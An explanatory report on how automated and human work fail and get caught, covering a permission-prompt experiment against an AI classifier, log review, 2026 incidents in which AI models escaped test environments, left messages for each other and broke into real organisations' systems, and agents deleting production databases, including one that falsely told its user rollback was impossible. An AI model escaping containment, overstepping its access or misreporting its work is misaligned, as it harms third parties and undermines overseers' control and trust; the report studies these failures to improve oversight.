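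Blockchain payments have been reversed in rare cases. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, and most of the network adopted a rule change that returned the money. A support desk that sends $40 to the wrong account can't expect the network to do the same. To have a chance of recovering the payment, it has to set up a safeguard beforehand, such as having a third party hold the money until both sides confirm the details.

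## Review: who reads the record and who approves the action

Logs and permission prompts reduce harm only if somebody notices the problem and has the time and authority to act. A company can have a person or a program approve an action beforehand, or have someone read the record afterwards. Evidence from 2026 suggests that people are bad at judging frequent approval requests, and that the record may never be read.

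### The swapped permission prompt

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and approved or refused an agent's commands when prompted. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

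The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, a setting of Claude Code in which an AI classifier checks the agent's actions before they run. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. The rest of the breakdown follows from those figures:

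| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have added very little. Testers stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%, compared with 89.0% with auto mode alone. Testers stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, which suggests that people and the classifier found some of the same commands hard to recognise.

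Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. The obvious explanation is that people stop reading after approving dozens of harmless commands. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest throughout, which could explain part of the fall, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result.

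The experiment gives no false-alarm rate for either side, so its block rates mean little. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

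In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some code may not have meant it to overwrite the project's history. The same error could occur at the support desk if a reviewing program treated a clerk's approval of one $40 refund as permission for the next.

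### Approval rates and harm in real sessions

Claude Code users who keep permission prompts on approve 97% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic. They may still be reviewing carefully, since a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most of them probably are.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That may well be true, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command. Plans are probably also easier to judge because they describe the purpose of the work in ordinary language.

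For a support desk, this is an argument for giving the clerk fewer decisions and more information about each. If 200 refunds a day need her approval and she spends two minutes on each, approvals take nearly seven hours. At five seconds each they take 17 minutes, but she can't be reading much. If a higher limit sent her only 20 refunds, she would have time to look at the customer's message and the order, but nobody would review the refunds just below the limit.

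Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. The rate was also lower under auto mode at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

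These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 100,000 sessions in each mode included 63 with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. This could happen if the classifier's blocks led the safety systems to flag harmless sessions. Anthropic doesn't publish the session numbers needed to determine whether it did. Users also chose their own mode, and some may approve by hand because their work is riskier.

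### What the comparison can support

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it announced the results along with its decision to make auto mode the default for most subscribers. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. A developer protecting two years of her own work might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated also usually take more care. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often an expert would catch a dangerous command on a system she runs herself.

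Outside companies also worked with Anthropic to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these examples to improve the classifier, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded. But with permission checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models still resisted all but 0.09% of such attempts, so the Trajectory Labs result is mostly evidence about the models, not the review.

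Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its earlier account describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, so a person remains the last reviewer in the hardest cases.

A more basic limit is that the testers and the classifier were both reviewing an AI agent's work, so the experiment only helps a company choose between two ways of supervising an agent. It doesn't show whether supervised agents do less harm than people doing the same task, or whether a manager would catch more mistakes in a colleague's work than the testers caught in the agent's. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same mistakes in work done by clerks and by agents, then count how many the reviewers noticed in each.

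An organisation can run a small version of this test on its own reviewers. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into real X-ray scans to see whether the screeners react. The support desk could send its clerk one fictitious refund a week for approval, provided the payment system never paid it.

### Reading the record afterwards

Reading a log after the event doesn't hold up the work, but it may take a long time. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, cites an example from an earlier study of Magentic-One, a team of five AI agents. The researchers asked the agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words.

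The log takes half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Checking only the answer would be faster with a list of birthplaces and a map. Reading the log makes sense only if it matters how the agents reached the answer.

It did matter in a case from Passi and Singh's own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, which was testing how well agents could do ordinary research tasks. One task used video data on fruit flies exposed to a small light that went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies. Its final figures were within the accepted range, so it passed.

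When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the average, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and checking only the final number would not have revealed the error. For example, if three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second, the average is 10, and an agent that measured only the second fly would also get 10. If it measured only the first, it would get 4.

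The case partly supports automated work, because the team could find the shortcut in the records the agent left. A student who took the same shortcut in a spreadsheet and handed in only the averages might not have been caught. But this team was looking for faults, because its project was meant to test agents. A laboratory that only wanted the averages would probably have accepted them.

A reviewer can sometimes catch a wrong method without reading everything. In another task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as the fly walks. If they don't, he can see at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis. Some errors don't show in the plot. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them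 from one, so an agent that moved data between them could shift every label by a frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

Passi and Singh recommend that builders show reviewers the signs that reveal a failure instead of all the raw data. They also want employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent, because a reviewer without these may take the blame for failures she could not have prevented. Their evidence comes from a few cases in one laboratory, so it can't show how common such errors are or how well the remedies work. The advice about what to show is still easy to apply at the support desk, where a daily list of customers who received three refunds in a month would be more useful to the clerk than the full log.

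### The evaluation incidents of 2026

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for a way to cheat on a test of their hacking ability.

People at OpenAI saw warning signs before the break-in of 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after another alert, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server that supplied software packages. Responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials,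 and testing resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff read the records and acted on them, but they dealt with the compromised server, not the agents' wider behaviour. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI did not connect its models with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

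Similar records at Anthropic had gone unread. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

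In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside testing firm's environment had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that it mistook for the fictional one and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the roughly one hour it was available. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

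Anthropic had kept transcripts of all these runs. It says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and the testing firm could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, adds that the company's monitoring had focused on other uses of its models. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most tests it ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

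Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviews a random 1% of 141,006 runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the six bad ones is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. A 10% sample raises the chance to 47%, and the company would need to review about 39% of the runs for a 95% chance. Reading every run by hand isn't realistic either. At half an hour each, 141,006 runs would keep one person busy for about 35 years, and the runs in these incidents each contained at least ten hours of activity.

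### What the search found and what it missed

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January and was the earliest of the four. The AI agent used in the July search to find relevant transcripts had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents.

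The fourth transcript included a clear sign of trouble. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. It tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked for other ways to reach the target, broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. No one at Anthropic discovered this for about seven months.

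Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and reduced the number to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". Infosecurity Magazine reported that there were no additional cases, which is a stronger claim. The first scan could also have missed an incident, or Claude could have misjudged one, perhaps because Claude shared a blind spot with the model that caused it.

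Even so, the stored records let Anthropic investigate in ways that would be impossible in most human workflows. It found three incidents within about a day of starting to look, up to three months after they had happened. It could also test its own explanation of them. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, mainly because the models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. By September it regretted relying so heavily on those statements, and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

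As part of the evidence, the researchers showed individual results from the malicious-package run to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its actions during the run. The researchers also restarted the model from a point in the transcript just before it committed to publishing the package, and gave it stronger evidence that the target was real. In 88% of the reruns, up from about 11%, it wrote that the target might be real, but it was about as likely to go ahead as before. When they told it outright that it was on the public internet, it stopped trying to publish the package by that route.

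### Programs that read logs

Outside investigators also have to deal with the volume of records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers examined the OpenAI incident, working with about 1,300 very long transcripts. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Companies that run many agents will need something similar, because only software can read every log. Usually, a program scans all the records and flags the suspicious ones for a person to examine. That person may have the same difficulty as the testers with their permission prompts. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a serious incident, and the program flags 99% of those runs and 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs, it will flag about ten real incidents and 1,000 harmless runs. A reviewer who dismissed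 every flag without reading it would be right about 99% of the time but would miss every incident.

Anthropic reported a related problem in August. Automated checks on the environments it uses to train its models had raised valid warnings, but human reviewers dismissed some of them as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

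An agent's explanations can mislead a reviewing program as well as a person. For this reason, the auto mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's account of why an action is safe. Log reviewers can likewise check what an agent did before considering the reasons it gave.

A support desk that uses such a program still needs to name someone to receive its warnings and give that person the authority to stop the agent. The desk could also decide in advance which warnings stop the agent automatically, such as a warning about a refund to an unknown card, so that the decision doesn't depend on who is on call.

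## What happens in practice: speed, detection and recorded incidents

Software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone reads a warning about it. People work more slowly, but their mistakes can go unnoticed for months. Whether automated work does less harm than human work depends on both how fast mistakes accumulate and how long they go unnoticed.

### A simple loss model

A rough estimate of the loss from a recurring error multiplies five numbers:

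loss = actions per hour × error rate × hours until stopped × harm per error × share not recovered

Suppose a clerk at the support desk updates 20 customer records an hour and gets 2% of them wrong because she misreads a new form. Her manager finds out after 40 hours of work. By then she has made

20 × 0.02 × 40 = 16 errors

An agent doing the same job updates 2,000 records an hour and gets 0.5% wrong, and the manager stops it after two hours. It has made

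2,000 × 0.005 × 2 = 20 errors

The agent's error rate is a quarter of the clerk's and the manager stops it 20 times sooner, but it makes more errors than the clerk because it works 100 times as fast. To limit the agent to 16 errors, the manager would have to stop it within 96 minutes. In 40 hours, it would make 400 errors.

Suppose each wrong address costs the desk $30 in lost parcels, and the desk recovers half. The clerk's errors then cost a net $240 and the agent's $300. If the agent's software keeps the old addresses, so the desk can recover three quarters, the net cost of the agent's errors falls to $150. A modest improvement in recovery can matter more than the difference in the number of errors.

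The comparison also depends on how much work there is. The agent updates 4,000 records in two hours, while the clerk updates 800 in 40 hours. If the desk has 800 records to update, the agent finishes in 24 minutes with four errors, and it doesn't matter that nobody was watching. Speed is mainly a danger when the supply of work is unlimited or when errors create more work.

The model is crude. It assumes a steady error rate, whereas a faulty rule gets every case it covers wrong and the rest right. It treats recovery as a fixed share, although a wrong address becomes harder to correct once a parcel has left. It also omits the cost of downtime during repairs, which is a large part of the loss in several real cases.

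### Knight Capital and the cost of speed

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because conventional trading software ran out of control for about 45 minutes. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

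Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July, engineers added code for a new trading programme. The code reused a flag, an on-off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the code that counted completed trades and signalled Power Peg to stop, but did not retest Power Peg.

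A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. When orders with the flag reached the eighth server, they started the old function, which kept trading because its count no longer worked.

The router produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 trades a second, at an average loss of roughly $115 each. A person who entered a wrong order every ten seconds would have made 270 in the same 45 minutes and, at the same average, lost about $31,000. The person would probably have lost even less, because Knight's own trading moved prices against it and raised its average loss. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

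From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". The emails recorded the error accurately and immediately, starting almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. They made no difference because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limit, raise an alert or block orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these had built up evenly in that account, it would have passed its limit in about a second, so only software could have enforced the limit in time.

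An attempted rollback made matters worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the old code handled orders with the reused flag and those servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth. The old code had been harmless only as long as it received no orders with that flag, so restoring it while those orders were arriving was unsafe.

The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. It also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to an earlier failure in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

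### CrowdStrike and the cost of repair

A company can stop an error quickly and still face an enormous repair. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update made computers crash, and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of these devices belonged to companies that run critical services, such as airlines.

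Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but it didn't repair the others. GeekWire reported that staff had to start each affected computer in safe mode, a restricted setting for repairs, and delete the faulty file. They had to do this by hand unless administrators could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million of them would take more than two million hours, or about 1,000 years of full-time work for one person.

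Thousands of people worked at once, which shortened the repair to days. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors, the programs it runs on customers' computers, were back online by 29 July. The company had reversed the update in its distribution system in little more than an hour, but this did not repair the customers' computers that were already damaged.

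CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own computers and then to those of early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company released the faulty update, a data file describing possible attack techniques, through a faster process. A checking program should have rejected the file but had a bug. CrowdStrike also relied on a successful test in March and on several earlier releases that had worked.

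If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected devices and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since promised to release such files in stages. A technician installing the file by hand would have noticed the problem when the first computer crashed, even without planning a staged release.

### How long human fraud lasts

Employee fraud is much slower. In ACFE's 2026 study, a typical case lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the median loss was $104,000, Professional Security reports. Knight lost more than that median every second, on average. The mean fraud loss was higher, at $1,457,000, because one case in five cost more than $1 million.

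Frauds that last longer usually cost more. According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months (a third of cases) and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years (5% of cases). Time alone may not explain the difference, since senior staff may be able to steal more and hide it for longer.

Tips revealed about 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees, according to Professional Security. A colleague may notice that a supplier's address is an empty building, even though every invoice looks correct. A company that replaces clerks with agents may lose some of this informal checking. Customers can still complain, but they usually see only their own case.

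ACFE also found that organisations with anti-fraud controls had lower losses and detected fraud sooner. Those organisations may differ in other ways, so the controls may not be the cause. The study can't cover undetected frauds, which may last much longer.

Twelve months would be an unfair figure for the clerk in the loss model, because people who commit fraud try to hide it. A clerk who has misread a form has no reason to hide the mistake, and customers will soon ask where their parcels are. Software errors do not always come to light quickly either. Horizon's false shortfalls continued for years, partly because the Post Office did not believe the people who reported them.

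### Four deleted databases

Database deletions allow a closer comparison between people and AI agents because both can make the same mistake with the same kind of command. The cases below show which safeguards worked, though they are not a representative sample.

#### GitLab, 2017

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost part of its main database on 31 January 2017. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that a standby copy of the database had fallen behind, and an engineer had to empty its data folder and start again. The engineer began emptying the folder on the main server by mistake and stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted.

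Several recovery methods then failed. The daily backup program was made for an older version of the database, so it stopped with an error each time and saved nothing. It sent emails about the errors, but the mail server rejected them. Staff had not turned on another type of disk backup for the database servers because they assumed the existing backups were enough. Engineers had already wiped the standby copy.

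GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Without it, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of changes. Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the snapshot was on slow disks. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, which it estimates affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code in customers' projects was stored separately and survived.

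The company found that nobody had been responsible for testing the backups. It decided to concentrate on recovery rather than forbid particular commands, because a safer delete command would not protect the data from a broken disk. It also decided to make server names more visible on engineers' screens.

The engineer's typed command ran at the speed of the computer, so in the loss model a person with powerful tools can carry out a single destructive action as fast as an agent can. The agent's extra speed matters when it makes many decisions in a row.

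#### Replit, 2025

In July 2025 an AI agent from the programming platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was building an application with the agent, had declared a freeze on all changes. The freeze was evidently only an instruction to the agent and didn't block its commands.

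The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent was wrong and the rollback did work. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also covered database changes. Anyone who had relied on the agent's account might have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged that account if he had known at the time what he had since learned.

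Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from those used by customers. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most useful measure, because it still works when the agent ignores an instruction.

#### PocketOS, 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent in the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers use. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account about 30 hours later.

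According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for a credential that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the credential to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. A single request deleted the database and the backups stored with it, without any confirmation step. The whole episode took nine seconds.

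Railway's account agrees on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a Railway credential on the user's machine and that this credential gave access to everything in the account. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower credentials, while Abdelwahab writes that they existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

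*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) gives a different account, in which the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service and then searched for the backups. The article draws on an interview with the head of a company that sells protection for such keys. The founder and the hosting company both had direct access to the evidence, and both describe a Railway credential and a single deletion request, so their account is much more likely to be right.

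Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes at once. The designers of the delay had not covered that interface because they expected programs to run tested scripts. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the programming interface as well.

When Crane published his account, he had restored a three-month-old backup and believed that all later data might be lost. Railway later recovered the database from its own systems, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. By then, customers had already arrived at rental companies on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane had spent that day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

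After the deletion, the agent wrote a list of the safety rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a confession. The list is useful evidence of which instructions the agent had received, but less reliable evidence of why it acted. The record of the request to Railway is firmer evidence, since it shows what the agent deleted and which credential it used.

#### A personal project, July 2026

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, covers the case. Its title quotes the agent's admission that it had destroyed the database and was to blame.

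The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands by itself. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. This command first empties a spare database to work in, but the agent gave it the production database instead. This affected all 22 tables, and two disappeared entirely because the program rebuilt the structure from outdated files that didn't include them.

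The agent noticed within minutes, stopped and reported what it had done. Most of the information was restored from backups and other sources, but the developer had to rebuild part of the site. The Replit agent, by contrast, gave a false report, and Abdelwahab remarked that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, but two cases are too few to show which behavior is typical.

A permission prompt might not have helped here, because the command's name suggests a harmless comparison and the danger was in one of its details. A separate test database would have been a better safeguard, because the agent could then have made the same mistake without touching the real data.

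#### What determined the loss

| Case | Permissions | Record of the mistake | Backups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab, a human engineer | Allowed deletion on the main server | The engineer noticed almost at once; staff published a detailed timeline | Daily backups had failed unnoticed; a snapshot taken by chance worked | About 18 hours of outage; six hours of changes lost |
| Replit agent | Freeze on changes did not block the command | The agent wrongly reported that rollback was impossible | Rollback worked | Data recovered |
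| PocketOS, Cursor agent | A credential for web addresses could delete everything | The request identified the volume and credential | Ordinary backups disappeared with the data; the host had others | Data recovered after more than 30 hours |
| Personal project, Claude Opus 5 | Full access to the live database | The agent reported the mistake itself | Partial | Most data recovered; site partly rebuilt |

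The largest confirmed permanent loss in the table followed a human error and was due to the state of the backups. In all four cases someone knew about the deletion quickly, so better logs would have saved little. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the three deletions by agents, because none of the agents needed to delete live data for its task. They would have helped less at GitLab, where the engineer had a legitimate reason to work on both servers.

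Stored copies helped in every case, but in two cases the company had not planned to use the copy that helped. GitLab had taken its snapshot for a test, and PocketOS's founder did not know whether Railway could recover anything. Both companies could have checked beforehand whether their backups worked by trying to restore one.

### Failed changes in software teams

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software professionals each year about how often their teams release changes, how often those changes fail and how quickly the teams recover. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% fall in release stability and a 1.5% fall in delivery speed.

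In DORA's 2025 report, based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, greater AI use had become associated with faster delivery of changes. Teams that used more AI still had less stable releases, with more failed changes and more unplanned repair work. In terms of the loss model, these teams took more actions per hour and apparently had a higher error rate.

DORA groups recovery time with its measures of speed, so the combined result doesn't show whether AI helps a team recover from a failed change. The survey answers are self-reported, and the teams that adopted AI most eagerly may have been less cautious from the start. Most of the AI use in the surveys was people writing code with an assistant, so the results are better evidence about people working with AI than about agents acting alone.

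Version control and automated testing make software development one of the easiest kinds of work to audit and reverse. Releases still became less stable, which suggests that teams can lose the benefit of these tools by making changes faster than they can check them.

### Why incident lists can't yield rates

One of the largest collections of reports of harm by AI agents comes from Cyera, a data security company. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude to clean and sort the records, reviewed the results by hand, and kept 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

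Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series promoting the launch of a product that guards against such incidents. The company therefore had an incentive to include doubtful cases, though that doesn't make the cases false.

The totals are also hard to follow, because the three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, and their sum of 218 matches neither 188 nor 344. Of the 137 incidents in the last category, 65 involved deleted data or code, 30 disrupted services, 23 silently corrupted information and 19 lost money. Some incidents come from individual users' complaints, and the categories include robotaxis that stopped in traffic as well as office agents.

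Some recorded incidents may be duplicates. Halamish and Tokarev describe three separate cases in which agents stuck in a loop ran up bills of $47,000. They may be right, but the identical sums could also come from one story that changed as people retold it. In one case, the loop made 2.3 million requests over a weekend, at about two cents each. Nearly all the harm therefore came from the speed of the requests and from nobody checking until Monday.

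The list of 188 incidents could not show how often agents cause harm, even if it were complete and accurate, because that also depends on how many tasks they completed. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if agents had completed a million comparable tasks, and about one in five million if they had completed a billion. The 188 incidents are 2.6% of the 7,246 records, but this is only the share of collected reports that met Cyera's criteria.

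The number of unreported incidents is also unknown. The 188 public incidents would imply a total of 1,880 if companies disclosed one in ten, and 188,000 if they disclosed one in a thousand. Halamish and Tokarev expect heavy underreporting, especially of leaked passwords and excessive permissions, which may leave no visible damage.

There were only 27 recorded cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. Programming agents became much more popular in the same period. If use and incidents both grew tenfold, agents would be no more dangerous than before. Press interest also grew, so a larger share of incidents may have become public.

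Incident lists can also preserve early mistakes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, records "significant data loss". Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS lost some data permanently, but the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, notes that Railway helped recover the data. Similarly, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still described the Replit deletion as one that Lemkin could not roll back. A count of permanent losses would therefore vary with the sources used.

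Comparison is difficult mainly because nobody keeps an equivalent list of incidents caused by people. The press reports it when an agent deletes a database, but when an engineer does the same, it is usually recorded only in an internal report, if at all. GitLab's case is well known because the company published its notes and broadcast the recovery live to about 5,000 viewers. Press coverage therefore makes it look as if agents delete far more databases than engineers do, which may not be true.

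Incident lists are still useful for learning what can go wrong. The PocketOS case alone revealed that Railway's website and programming interface treated the same deletion differently. To calculate failure rates, an organisation has to count tasks as well as failures, which execution logs make much easier for automated work.

### Comparing people and machines on the same task

Very few studies give people and automated systems the same task and follow their errors until they are detected and recovered from. ACFE's data cover human fraud, Cyera's cover AI incidents, and DORA's cover teams that use AI to varying degrees. Anthropic's approval experiment compared people with a classifier, but only as reviewers of an agent's work. None of these sources has enough data to estimate all five terms of the loss model for both a clerk and an agent.

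Part of the reason may be the number of cases such a study needs. Suppose a support desk randomly assigns address changes to a clerk with a true error rate of 2% or an automated agent with a true error rate of 0.5%. The desk would need about 860 changes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The clerk could finish her share in 43 hours, so this part is practical for a large company.

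But the clerk would make only about 17 errors in those changes, and the agent about four. Four errors are far too few to estimate how long the desk takes to notice the agent's mistakes, or how many it can correct. To get 100 errors from each, the desk would need about 5,000 changes by the clerk and 20,000 by the agent. The clerk's changes would take 250 hours, and somebody would have to check all 25,000 independently to find the errors the desk had missed.

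Planting errors would be an easier way to measure detection and recovery, but it would not measure how often errors occur. It would work best for ordinary mistakes, such as wrong addresses, because planting a serious one, such as deleting a live database, would do too much damage.

A trial would probably miss rare disasters. If an agent destroyed a database once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 20,000 tasks would have only an 18% chance of including such a failure. The desk could correctly conclude that the agent made fewer mistakes than the clerk and still have no good estimate of how often the agent would make the most damaging one.
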